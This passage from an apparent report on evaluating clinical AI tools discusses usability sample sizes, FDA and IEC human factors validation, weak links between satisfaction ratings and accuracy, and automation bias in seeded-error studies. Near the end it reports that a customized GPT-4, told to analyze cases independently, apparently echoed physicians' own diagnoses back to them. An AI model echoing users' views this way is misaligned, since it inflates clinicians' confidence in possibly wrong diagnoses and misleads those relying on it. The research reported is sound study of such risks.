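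Results also vary with who happens to take part. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. These percentages cover only problems that at least one of the 60 users ran into.

### What saturation means

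Interviewers often stop when they reach saturation, the point at which further interviews yield little or no new information. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes a way to calculate it. Researchers count the themes in the first few interviews and compare that count with the number of new themes in the next two or three. If the first five interviews contain 40 themes and the next two add two, the share of new information is 5%, which is low enough to stop under the looser of the paper's two suggested thresholds.

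Common themes tend to come up early, but some new material keeps appearing. In a study of 60 interviews, Guest and colleagues found 92% of the themes within the first 12. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed five studies of 30 to 70 interviews each. Researchers had used 90% of their codes after 15 to 23 interviews, but the last new code came in or near the final interview. In each study, roughly half of the codes that appeared after the 90% point applied to just one interview.

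Missing a point that only one clinician would raise may not matter much in a study of attitudes, but it could matter a great deal for safety, because that clinician may be the only one who saw the software attach a result to the wrong patient. Researchers judging saturation, the point at which new interviews stop raising new themes, would count that report as one theme, just like a complaint about the font. Once they reach saturation, they can reasonably claim to have heard most of what similar clinicians would tell them, but they have not estimated how often the tool fails or how badly its failures would harm patients.

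### Failures that never come up in a session

Adding participants doesn't help find rare AI failures unless it also adds cases. All twelve UK pathologists worked on the same case. If an AI fails on one case in 100 and researchers pick a single case at random, the chance that the AI fails on it is 1%, whether they show it to 12 pathologists or 1,200.

Many prototypes have no working AI, so testing them with clinicians cannot reveal the AI's errors. SATURN's developers had not yet connected its AI, so the GPs saw sample suggestions. Köhler and colleagues say they could not fully evaluate the tool's usefulness or acceptance. Arun, Dahlem and colleagues (2025), in *From Insights to Interface*, also used simulated output when five ophthalmologists tested a prototype for reading eye scans. One participant asked what a blue box on the scan was marking and whether it was always accurate. A simulation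 could help the designers label the box better, but it could not show how accurate the AI would be.

If researchers using a working model choose only cases it gets right, the session will go smoothly but won't show what happens when the model errs. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by deliberately including cases that AICare predicted wrongly.

Participants often already know the tool or its developers. The five GPs who tested SATURN had helped define its requirements. In *Co-Designing a Clinician-Centered Video Gait Assessment System for Cerebral Palsy*, 12 of the 19 testers belonged to the project's advisory group, and a researcher who had helped develop the prototype ran the sessions, though with a fixed script and neutral prompts. These participants are easier to recruit and often give detailed feedback, but they may find the screens clearer than a newcomer would and may be reluctant to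 criticize something they helped make. For this reason, Köhler and colleagues planned to include five newcomers in their next test.

Clinicians also cannot report an error they did not notice. The UK pathologists quickly saw that the AI had measured a margin on an image without cancer. If the AI had instead given a plausible measurement that was off by a millimeter, and they had believed it, they would not have mentioned the error during the session or the interview. An observer could catch such an error only by knowing the correct measurement and comparing it with the final report.

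### Hazards that accuracy figures leave out

Defenders of qualitative research can reply that accuracy studies miss hazards too. An accuracy study of SATURN might give the model a complete list of symptoms and find that it performs very well, but would not reveal that GPs type some of those symptoms into a box that the search ignores. Seeing one GP do this is enough to show that the hazard exists, so a sample of five does not undermine the finding.

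*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) gives several more examples from the development of AI Consult, an LLM-based tool that checks clinicians' notes for possible errors at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The paper describes the design problems that Penda found before and during a study of almost 40,000 patient visits. The tool displays a green, yellow or red result, and clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before they can continue.

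In an early version, a red alert about a previous step could appear while a clinician was still typing notes. Acknowledging it triggered a check of the current step, which sent her unfinished notes to the model. This could produce another red alert, which she also had to acknowledge, and the cycle could repeat. Testers noticed the loop, and engineers changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check. Testing the model on finished notes could not have found this fault, because the problem was the timing of the software's calls to the model.

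Testing also showed that the thresholds were badly set, with red alerts appearing too often for gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to ask for, but collecting them all would have changed the clinicians' way of working too drastically, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold. Korom and colleagues warn that clinicians may start to ignore alerts when there are too many. Sessions with clinicians can show this risk, but someone has to count the useful warnings that a more lenient threshold suppresses.

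Some problems appeared only in real clinics. Penda's staff shadowed clinicians at work and found that the tool's advice often arrived too late because many people were using the system at once. This delay had not appeared in tests before deployment. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Watching and interviewing clinicians are the right methods when a team is still designing a tool, or has just put one into a clinic and needs to know how people work with it. They also help when a team can see from its data that something is wrong but not why. In the first month, clinicians who could see AI Consult's alerts corrected only slightly more of the serious problems than colleagues who could not. By working with the clinicians, Penda learned that some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. It coached them to write the notes earlier, while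 they could still change the prescription.

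## Simulated-use tests that count errors in operating the software

After formative testing, once a medical device's design is final, regulators expect the manufacturer to carry out human factors validation, which checks that people can operate the device without making dangerous mistakes. Representative users perform realistic tasks on the finished product, usually with simulated patients, while observers record every use error. This is the kind of usability testing most closely linked to safety, because the manufacturer chooses the tasks by how badly a mistake could hurt someone.

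### The rules in force in 2026

The international standard is *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (IEC, 2020), known as IEC 62366-1. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2015, amended it in 2020, and plans to keep the text stable until 2028. A manufacturer has to specify who will use the device and where, identify the parts of the interface where errors could affect safety, describe how those errors could lead to harm, and select scenarios for a final (summative) test. It then designs the interface, runs formative tests during design, and finishes with the summative test. The process covers correct use and honest mistakes. It can identify deliberate misuse, but it does not assess or reduce that risk.

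The main US document is FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), which contains recommendations, not legal requirements. FDA issued it on August 3, 2, replacing a 2016 version. The consultancy Emergo by UL, in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), reports that the new version aligns the terminology with international standards and leaves FDA's expectations for validation tests unchanged. Research Collective, another consultancy, also thinks manufacturers will need to make few substantive changes.

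A second FDA guidance document, in effect since August 1, 2026, covers the evidence manufacturers send to the agency. FDA staff explained it at a public briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). Even if mistakes with a new device could cause serious harm, its manufacturer may not need to submit a validation test, depending on how complex the interface is, how people have fared with similar ones and how well existing safeguards work. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions* (Lenz, 2026) advises companies to have the results ready anyway, because reviewers usually expect to see them. Still, FDA may authorize a device without reviewing such a test.

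AI-specific guidance is at an early stage. The German standards institute lists August 2026 as the start date for *IEC/CD TS 62366-3* (2026), a project on usability engineering for devices that use AI and machine learning.

### From a list of dangerous tasks to a retest

The earlier version of the US guidance, FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), explains each step in detail. A company with a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, for example, would begin by describing the users, the places where they work and the interface. Emergency doctors may glance at the result between patients in a noisy department, while radiologists study it in a dark room.

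Next, the company identifies critical tasks, which are those that would or could cause serious harm to a patient or user if done wrongly or not at all. Harm includes compromised medical care. Opening the right patient's X-ray and distinguishing the message "no collapsed lung found" from "image could not be analyzed" are both critical tasks. The company does not have to estimate how likely each mistake is, because FDA considers likelihood very difficult to determine and the severity of the possible harm a more meaningful guide.

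The company then tries to remove the hazards before the test. FDA prefers design changes that make a mistake impossible or easier to notice, followed by protective measures such as warning screens. Instructions and training come last because people forget them or don't have the manual to hand.

At least 15 people from each distinct group of users take part in the validation test, so the X-ray program would probably need 15 emergency doctors and 15 radiologists. Company employees do not normally qualify. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour before the test, because people forget some of what they learn. They may consult the manual, but the moderator does not tell them to. They do not think aloud, because people don't do that at work. The company decides in advance what counts as success on each task.

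Observers record use errors and close calls, in which someone makes a potentially harmful mistake but recovers in time. For example, a doctor might open the wrong patient's X-ray, notice the name and close it. Observers cannot see whether a doctor knows that the program is unsuitable for children, so the moderator asks open, neutral questions to check such knowledge.

Afterwards, the moderator interviews participants about every error. The FDA does not accept interviews in place of observation, because users may not notice their own errors.

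The team then traces the causes. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a user who is interrupted while entering a patient's data leaves some fields blank without realizing it, which could lead to a misdiagnosis. The device gave no warning that data were missing, so the manufacturer adds an alert and tests again to see whether it works. A plan to fix the fault in the next version is not enough, and neither is a promise to train users better without evidence that the training helps.

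Some errors persist however the interface is redesigned. In another example, several people don't disinfect a finger before a blood glucose test, although they have read the warning and know the risk. FDA would accept this residual risk because a new interface probably would not change their habits and the benefits of the meter outweigh the risk of infection.

### What such tests have found in hospital software

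Two studies of health-record software, neither of which involved AI, show what researchers can learn by recording people at work on simulated patients.

*A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records* (2018) compared Epic and Cerner systems at four health-care organizations, two using each vendor. At each site, 12 to 15 emergency physicians worked through six scenarios while the researchers recorded their keystrokes, mouse clicks and screens. For some tasks, the average number of clicks differed eightfold between sites and the average time ninefold. Error rates ranged from 16.7% to 25% for an X-ray task, from 0 to 30% for a Tylenol task, and from 16.7% to 50% for a task involving a drug with a tapering dose. The study concludes that safety depends on how each organization sets up the software as well as on the vendor's design. If so, a test at one hospital may reveal little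 about the same product at another.

The error rates are rough. A rate of 16.7% probably means two physicians out of 12, and 50% may mean six out of 12. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The study is much better evidence that physicians often make mistakes on routine tasks than that one site is safer than another.

Reale, Ariosto and colleagues (2023), in *Medication Safety Amid Technological Change*, recorded both errors and SUS scores as a US hospital replaced its system for giving medication. With both systems, nurses scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the drug. Fifteen nurses took part, though only seven completed all three rounds, and each round included six tasks. The researchers counted an error as safety-related if it could have affected a real patient's safety. Dividing the errors they list by the number of nurses gives these averages:

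| Round | Nurses | Safety-related errors per nurse | Mean SUS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 12 | 3.1 | 69.6 |
| New system, before launch | 14 | 2.4 | 53.9 |
| New system, four months after launch | 9 | 1.2 | 63.6 |

The nurses made far fewer safety-related errors in the last round than with the old system, yet they rated the new system lower on the SUS. Someone who saw only those ratings might have concluded that the change had made things worse. The differences in SUS scores could be due to chance, however, and some of the drop in errors may be due to practice, since the nurses had done the same tasks in earlier rounds.

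The recordings also pointed to specific causes. The dosing instructions for one kind of insulin order appeared as a single line of numbers, colons, semicolons and equal signs, and in every round at least one nurse misread them. A hospital can fix that line without knowing exactly how many nurses would misread it.

The totals depend heavily on what the researchers count. In the last round, seven of the nine nurses failed a task on recording drugs given while the computers were down, because they entered them as ordinary doses, but Reale and colleagues listed no safety-related errors for this task. Eight of the nine succeeded at a messaging task, but five did not message the pharmacy about a second insulin order, which the researchers counted as a safety-related error. An AI developer who reports "no safety-related errors" should therefore also publish the definition of a safety-related error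 and the list of failed tasks.

### What an error-free test can rule out

Suppose 15 emergency doctors all open the right X-ray. Their true error rate could still be substantial. As with the usability problems that a small test misses, the chance that n users all avoid a mistake with probability p is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual upper bound on the error rate, with 95% confidence:

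> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 users, the bound is about 18%. If 18% of all doctors would open the wrong X-ray, a test with 15 of them would still be error-free one time in 20. If 10% would, the test would be error-free about one time in five. For larger samples, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of users.

| Trials without an error | Highest error rate still compatible with the result |
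|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would affect 100 patients a year. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Having 15 doctors do the task 200 times each would not be enough, because the trials need to be independent. A doctor who misunderstands the patient list may make the same mistake every time, and the 15 may not include anyone who misunderstands it.

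### Why regulators accept small samples

FDA describes validation tests as primarily qualitative, because their purpose is to find out which part of the interface caused an error and whether a change could prevent it. It does not use them to estimate error rates and sets no numerical pass mark. In one of its hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line that is still connected to the patient. They say the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no error say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen without needing to know how common the error is, and nobody makes it in the next test.

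FDA also argues that no formula can give the correct sample size, because the chance of running into a problem is unknown beforehand and varies with the user, the setting and the problem. Its minimum of 15 participants is based partly on Faulkner's experiment, in which every random group of 15 found at least 90% of the known problems. That makes 15 a sensible minimum for a test meant to find common faults.

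A much larger simulation would be expensive and might still misestimate the error rate in a real clinic. Participants know someone is watching them and may be more careful than they would be at the end of a night shift.

Small tests can also be more informative than the 18% bound suggests, because the moderator can stage a rare situation for every participant. Suppose two patients with the same name appear on the list in one session out of 1,000. An observer in a clinic might wait weeks to see this, but in a simulation all 15 doctors can face it. If none of them opens the wrong X-ray, the error rate in that situation is probably below 18%, so this mix-up would happen in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 sessions. The calculation works only if the company knows how often the situation arises and doctors behave in the test as they do at work. It also covers only the situations that someone thought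 to stage.

### Perfect operation, wrong diagnosis

Suppose the program labels an X-ray "no collapsed lung found" when the lung has collapsed. A doctor opens the right X-ray, reads the label correctly and sends the patient home. FDA's 2016 definition of use error, like ISO's, excludes results caused by device failure alone. It also covers only user behavior that the manufacturer did not expect. If the manufacturer expected doctors to rely on the label, this doctor made no use error and would get a perfect score in a test of operating the software.

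The 2026 rules on submissions reflect the same division. At its briefing, FDA gave the example of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. If the manufacturer changes the detection algorithm but not the interface, the intended users or how they use the software, the human factors part of its submission needs only a conclusion and a short summary. That is reasonable for errors in operating the software, and FDA has separate requirements for diagnostic performance. But a new algorithm can change how users behave even when the interface stays the same. If it raises twice as many false alarms, for example, doctors may start to dismiss true alarms as well.

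Validation tests can detect that kind of dismissal. In one of FDA's hypothetical task failures, a user does not respond to a warning that a device is overheating because the device has given repeated false alarms. FDA suggests reducing the false alarms as one remedy. By the same logic, a doctor who ignores a correct mark on an X-ray has failed a task. A test can detect this failure if it includes a correct mark and a realistic frequency of false alarms.

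A manufacturer could also make noticing a wrong output a critical task. This fits FDA's definition, because failing to notice could cause serious harm. If the instructions tell doctors to examine every X-ray themselves before accepting the label, skipping this step could count as a use error, because the manufacturer did not expect it. The moderator would have to include some X-rays that the program had labeled wrongly and whose true diagnosis was already known.

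Such a test would be worth running because it could expose interface faults that make wrong output hard to catch. For example, the colored overlay might cover the edge of the lung, or doctors might need several clicks to see the original image. Fifteen users per group should be enough to find the more common faults.

Testing whether doctors catch the software's false labels would still leave much about its safety unknown. Every competent doctor should be able to open the right X-ray, but good doctors miss some collapsed lungs even without software. When a doctor accepts a false label, the cause may be the label, the screen or a difficult X-ray, and the team needs a comparison with doctors working unaided to tell which. The results also depend on the choice of cases, because doctors will notice nearly all the errors if the company includes only glaring ones.

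The number of responses would also be small. Suppose 15 doctors each see two wrong labels and, between them, accept nine of the 30. The estimated acceptance rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%, even if we treat all 30 responses as independent. Seeded-error experiments are designed to measure directly how often clinicians follow wrong output.

No redesign is likely to make doctors catch every plausible mistake, so some residual risk will remain. FDA accepts that risk only if the device's benefits outweigh it. A manufacturer can argue this without much data when the risk is that people do not disinfect a finger. When the risk is a false "no collapsed lung found", the manufacturer needs to know how often the program is wrong, how often doctors accept the error and how many diagnoses they would have missed without the program.

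## Whether clinicians' ratings track correct performance

Researchers need cases with known diagnoses and hours of clinicians' time to measure how often clinicians accept wrong output. A questionnaire takes only a few minutes, and it could replace some of that work if clinicians who diagnose more accurately with a tool also rated it higher. Researchers have looked for such a link in office software, hospital records and experiments with AI advice.

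Researchers usually express the link between ratings and performance as a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If r is 1, the two rise together in a straight line, and if it is 0, knowing one does not help predict the other. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

### Weak links in ordinary software

For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007), Hornbæk and Law requested raw data from 386 studies and received usable data from 73. The studies' topics ranged from pointing devices to drafting privacy rules. In the 39 studies that measured both effectiveness (mostly error rates and task completion) and satisfaction, the average correlation was 0.164, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.23. Satisfaction therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in effectiveness (0.164² ≈ 0.027).

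The link was weak but fairly consistent, since 86% of these studies found a positive one. People also made fewer errors with the interfaces they preferred, about 13% against 18%. In an earlier review of 57 papers, Nielsen and Levy found that users preferred the system they performed better with in about three-quarters of cases. At that rate, a developer who chose between two designs by asking users which they preferred would pick the one they performed worse with about one time in four.

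Users were not reliable judges of their own success either. In six of the 73 studies, researchers asked users how well they thought they had done. Their answers correlated with their actual results at 0.22 on average, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.23 to 0.80. Six studies are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the wide range suggests that how well users' confidence tracks their performance may vary greatly between products.

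### Why some studies find stronger links

Sauro and Lewis, in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), got much higher figures from 90 usability tests of products such as printers, accounting software and websites. Ratings that users gave right after each task correlated with task completion at 0.51, while questionnaires filled in at the end of the test, such as the SUS, correlated with it at only 0.24.

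One way to picture these numbers is to take two users at random and ask how often the more satisfied one also did better. If both measures follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which is only roughly true of task completion, the answer is:

> P(more satisfied user did better) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

| What the researchers compared | Size of r | Shared variation | More satisfied user did better |
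|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and effectiveness (Hornbæk and Law) | 0.16 | 2.7% | 55% |
| End-of-test rating and errors (Sauro and Lewis) | 0.16 | 2.6% | 55% |
| End-of-test rating and completion (Sauro and Lewis) | 0.24 | 5.8% | 58% |
| Rating after each task and errors (Sauro and Lewis) | 0.44 | 19% | 65% |
| Rating after each task and completion (Sauro and Lewis) | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |

A coin toss would give 50%. The two teams largely agree about questionnaires that users fill in at the end of a test, the source of most published usability scores for diagnostic tools. Sauro and Lewis suspect that these ratings also reflect things outside the test, such as past experience with the product or feelings about the brand.

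The correlation also depends on what researchers average before they calculate it. Sauro and Lewis found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and completion among users who had done the same task, and 0.68 when they averaged the ratings for each task and compared the tasks. Averaging cancels out personal habits, such as one user's tendency to give high marks, and leaves the difficulty of the task. A developer can therefore use average ratings to learn that doctors struggle to compare two scans, but not to identify the doctor who compared the wrong ones.

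In 2014, Kortum and Peres reported "reasonably strong" correlations between SUS scores and task success, both for individual users and for system averages. They found this in a field study and in a laboratory study where they controlled how successful users could be. So SUS scores tend to fall when people fail at their tasks, although Kortum and Peres call the correlations far from perfect.

Sauro and Lewis argue that even modest correlations are useful, because psychologists accept 0.30 as enough to justify using a test in personnel decisions. That makes sense for an employer ranking many applicants, but a hospital considering a diagnostic tool needs to know how often it will lead to a wrong diagnosis. Even a perfect correlation would show only which of several tools was the most accurate, and all of them might be too inaccurate to use.

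Ratings can follow performance only if users can tell how they did. Sauro and Lewis print a small dataset in which four of eight users failed the last task. One of the four still rated it 4 out of 7, as high as any rating in the dataset. We can't tell from the data whether this user knew about the failure, but Sauro and Lewis note that people may be unaware of errors in the outcome of a task. A missed diagnosis is an error of this kind. Mistakes along the way, such as clicking on the wrong menu, are easier to notice and were much more common in Sauro and Lewis's tests. Hornbæk and Law found that such mistakes correlated at 0.44 with efficiency, compared with 0.16 for errors in the outcome. Users lose time when they click on the wrong thing, but may lose none when they give a wrong final answer.

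### What hospital records add

*Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) compared physicians' ratings of their hospital's electronic health record with the hospital's score on a safety test, at 112 US hospitals. The 5,689 physicians responded to eight statements in a survey modeled on the SUS. For the safety test, hospitals entered dangerous medication orders for simulated patients and recorded whether the software displayed an alert. Hospitals scored 67% on average. A rating one point better on the five-point scale was associated with a test score 1.1 percentage points higher.

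This link is statistically clear but small. Going from the worst possible rating to the best would correspond to only about 4 points on the test, whereas hospitals in the West scored about 15 points higher than those in the Midwest. Classen and colleagues suggest that some hospitals put more work into both usability and correct performance, and do not claim that better usability caused the higher scores. The paper also describes the rating scale as running from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) but treats a higher rating as better. The description is probably a mistake, but if it is right, hospitals with worse usability ratings scored higher on the test.

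Safety here means that the software warns about dangerous prescriptions. The test does not measure whether physicians heed the warnings or whether patients come to harm. The link between physicians' ratings and test performance was strongest for interactions between two drugs. There was no clear link for checks of a drug against the patient's diagnosis, and the link was slightly negative for laboratory checks and for monitoring checks. Classen and colleagues point out that hospitals do badly on these three types of check, but hospitals did worst on checks against the patient's age, where the link was positive. Another possible reason for the weak overall link is that physicians can judge the alerts they see but cannot easily notice when one is missing.

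Kennedy, Kerns and colleagues (2019), in *Safeuristics!*, found a much stronger link, but it was between two sets of expert opinions. Two hospital doctors and a usability researcher looked for problems in a mobile app for hospital records and graded the severity of 28 of them from 0 to 4. Two physicians who specialize in health software and two safety officers then graded the same problems by their potential to harm patients. The usability grades explained 42% of the variation in the physicians' safety grades and 49% of the variation in the safety officers'.

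Kennedy and colleagues did not count users' errors or injured patients, and the two physicians agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance. The result is a reasonable argument for fixing the worst usability problems first. It does not show that a tool with satisfied users is safe, because the researchers did not ask users how satisfied they were.

A satisfaction survey could easily miss one of the problems the experts found. When a doctor cancels an order, the app crosses it out on the screen, but the cancellation takes effect only once she signs it. She can close the app without being reminded to sign. The experts gave this their worst usability grade, yet a doctor who believed she had canceled the order would have no reason to rate the app lower.

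### Why diagnosis is the hard case

Clinicians' usability ratings can miss failures that take time to surface. Price, Weber and colleagues, in *Evaluation of eHealth System Usability and Safety*, describe an accident at a New York hospital. A doctor who wanted to limit a potassium drip to one liter typed the limit into a comment field. The nurses did not treat the comment as an instruction, and the drip ran for 36 hours. A second doctor, who did not realize that anyone had already treated the patient's low potassium, ordered two more injections. On Monday, a blood test showed that the patient's potassium was severely high. Neither doctor would have known to mention the problem in a usability questionnaire sent out on Sunday.

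After a missed diagnosis, there may be no such blood test. A tool might rank migraine first for a woman who has a small bleed around the brain, and her doctor might agree and send her home. If she then collapses and goes to another hospital, the doctor may never hear of it. In a usability test, clinicians fill in the questionnaire at the end of the session. Unless the researchers have told them the correct diagnoses by then, the clinicians can only rate how convincing the output seemed.

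Clinicians' ratings then depend on the errors they notice, which can make a less accurate tool look better. For example, one tool might be wrong in 5 of 100 cases, with errors so absurd that clinicians notice four of them. Another might be wrong in 15 of 100 cases, with errors so plausible that clinicians notice only three. They might well give the first tool the lower rating, although the second is wrong three times as often.

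### Experiments with AI advice

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared ratings and performance directly in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed 24 photographs of meals to members of the public recruited online, who decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong a quarter of the time. In the main group, 65 people saw two kinds of explanation. For half of the meals, they saw a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognized, and for the other half, they saw four photographs of meals that it classed as similar.

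Most people preferred the ingredient list (63%) and trusted it more (65%). When the advice was right, they did about equally well with either explanation. When it was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with the photographs but 48% with the ingredient list. A developer who went by the ratings would have chosen the ingredient list, even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

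People's preferences also changed with the task. When the researchers asked 183 other people to predict the AI's decision instead of judging the meals themselves, 62% preferred the photographs. So did eight of 11 people who judged the meals while thinking aloud. The researchers suspect that talking made these people examine the explanations more closely. If so, clinicians' ratings after a think-aloud test may not carry over to their ordinary work.

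Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether the design of the software could make people think harder. Their 199 participants, again members of the public, had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with a better one. In some versions, the AI's advice appeared immediately. In others, people had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

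Making people decide, wait or click before they saw the AI's advice helped when the AI picked the wrong ingredient. They followed the wrong advice 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw it immediately, and they found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8%. But people without any AI found it in 49%, so the delay only partly offset the harm from the wrong advice. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the two groups with AI did equally well, and both beat the people without it.

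The versions that reduced overreliance were less popular, though the evidence is more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. Participants rated them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), a statistically clear difference. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, but these differences could be due to chance. There was a clearer pattern across individuals, as participants who trusted or liked a version more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. The researchers measured preference with a statement about wanting to use the system frequently, which is also the first statement of the SUS.

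The participants in these experiments were members of the public making decisions about food. Clinicians know far more about diagnosis and have more to lose from a mistake, so the experiments cannot show how large the gap between ratings and performance is in medicine. They do show that people can prefer one version of a tool even though they catch fewer errors with it.

Price and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in hospital software. Doctors may find a prescribing program less usable if they have to click on medication alerts, and letting them skip steps may please them but make the program less safe. Usability and safety can also go together, since an uncluttered screen is easier to use and may help prevent mistakes. If ratings drop after a developer adds a safeguard, the developer should count errors with and without it before deciding whether to remove it.

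### Two trials with physicians

In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, the trial of software that drafts reports on nerve and muscle tests, physicians rated the software's ease of use at 1.7 out of 5, blaming an awkward interface and the lack of integration with their reporting tools. They nevertheless believed it had improved their reports. Specialists who did not know which reports had involved the AI gave an average quality score of 0.94 out of 1 both to the 100 reports written with it and to the 100 written without it. The low rating for ease of use therefore did not correspond to worse reports, and the scores did not support the physicians' belief that their reports had improved.

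The AI's unedited drafts scored only 0.70, so the final quality depended on the physicians' revisions. The physicians cut the average report from about 205 words to 93 and deleted most of the AI's recommendations. The trial found no link between satisfaction and the amount of revision, but it included only three physicians and was very unlikely to detect one.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a customized version of GPT-4, now an old model, with 70 US physicians. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first answered with conventional resources such as medical websites, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could revise after seeing its response. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

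The physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI second and 85% when they used it from the start. Both gains over conventional resources were statistically significant, but the difference between the two ways of using the AI was not. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section, and neither group of physicians did better. These percentages are shares of the available points, so a score of 85% does not mean that 85% of the diagnoses were right.

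Nearly all the physicians (96% in one group and 97% in the other) agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. On average, they had good reason to be more confident. But among those who consulted the AI second, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases (about 8%), rose in 52 and stayed the same in 83. The survey asked about confidence only once, at the end, so it does not show how confident physicians were in the 12 cases that got worse. Because almost everyone gave the same answer, its results also cannot be used to distinguish the physicians whom the AI helped from those whom it misled.

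Some of that confidence may have come from the AI repeating physicians' own diagnoses back to them. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyze each case by itself before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts made them doubt that it did. In a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. A physician who finds her own diagnoses on the AI's list may think the AI reached them independently, and could become more confident in them even when they are wrong.

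## What clinicians do when the tool is wrong

The clinician who reads the output is the usual safeguard against errors in it, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI output effectively. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, can lead a radiologist to act on a false mark (an error of commission) or to miss a tumor because the program did not mark it (an error of omission).

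The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that people follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgment is better than their own. They may well be right about the system's judgment. A doctor who is right 65% of the time should usually defer to a program that is right 95% of the time, but it is hard to tell which cases are the exceptions.

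### Counting changed answers

In a seeded-error test, researchers record a clinician's first diagnosis, show the clinician a tool's output that is either right or deliberately wrong, and record the final diagnosis. The researchers can then count how many errors clinicians corrected, how many right answers they abandoned and how often they rejected good advice.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. The participants looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and decided whether each was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. They then saw the same photographs in a different order, with probabilities from a fictitious AI. The probabilities favored the wrong diagnosis for three of the photographs.

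| First answer | AI's suggestion | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

When the AI contradicted a right first answer, participants ended up wrong in 174 of 322 cases (54%). When it correctly contradicted a wrong first answer, they ended up right in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). They gave up right answers about as readily as they corrected wrong ones, which suggests that they could barely tell good advice from bad. However, the three photographs with wrong suggestions were harder, as participants working without the AI were right 41% of the time on these and 67% of the time on the others.

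The 284 cases in the first row are odd, because the participant changed a right answer that matched the AI's suggestion. People sometimes answer differently when they see the same picture twice, so some of the 174 harmful switches would probably have happened without the AI. Researchers can estimate how many by asking another group to judge the pictures twice without advice. The counts also imply a final accuracy of 78% on the photographs with right suggestions, but Hedman and colleagues report 83% elsewhere in the paper.

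Incorrect AI suggestions clearly misled the most experienced physicians in the study by Hedman and colleagues, whose accuracy on the three photographs fell from 56% to 36%. Hedman and colleagues write that these physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions" because their automation bias score was 0.9, and values above 1 are supposed to mean that the AI misled people. But the score appears to be the number of right answers abandoned divided by the number kept, since 174 / 148 gives the overall score of 1.2. A score of 0.9 would then mean that they abandoned about 47% of their right answers.

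Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, tested a real tool that was right on 95 of 100 ear images. Thirteen ear specialists and residents diagnosed the images alone and again three months later with the tool. In the second round, they corrected 384 errors and made 46 new ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the tool had agreed with the clinician's original, correct diagnosis, and Yi and colleagues attributed these 33 errors to inconsistency over the three months.

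That leaves 13 right answers that clinicians abandoned after wrong advice. This is far fewer than the 384 corrections, but the published counts imply that a clinician was right and the tool wrong only 41 to 46 times, so clinicians gave up the right answer in roughly 30% of those cases. Some of the 384 corrections may also reflect the clinicians' three additional months of experience. Still, the tool was accurate enough that rejecting its advice was usually a mistake. Clinicians who did so ended up right in only 33 of 104 cases.

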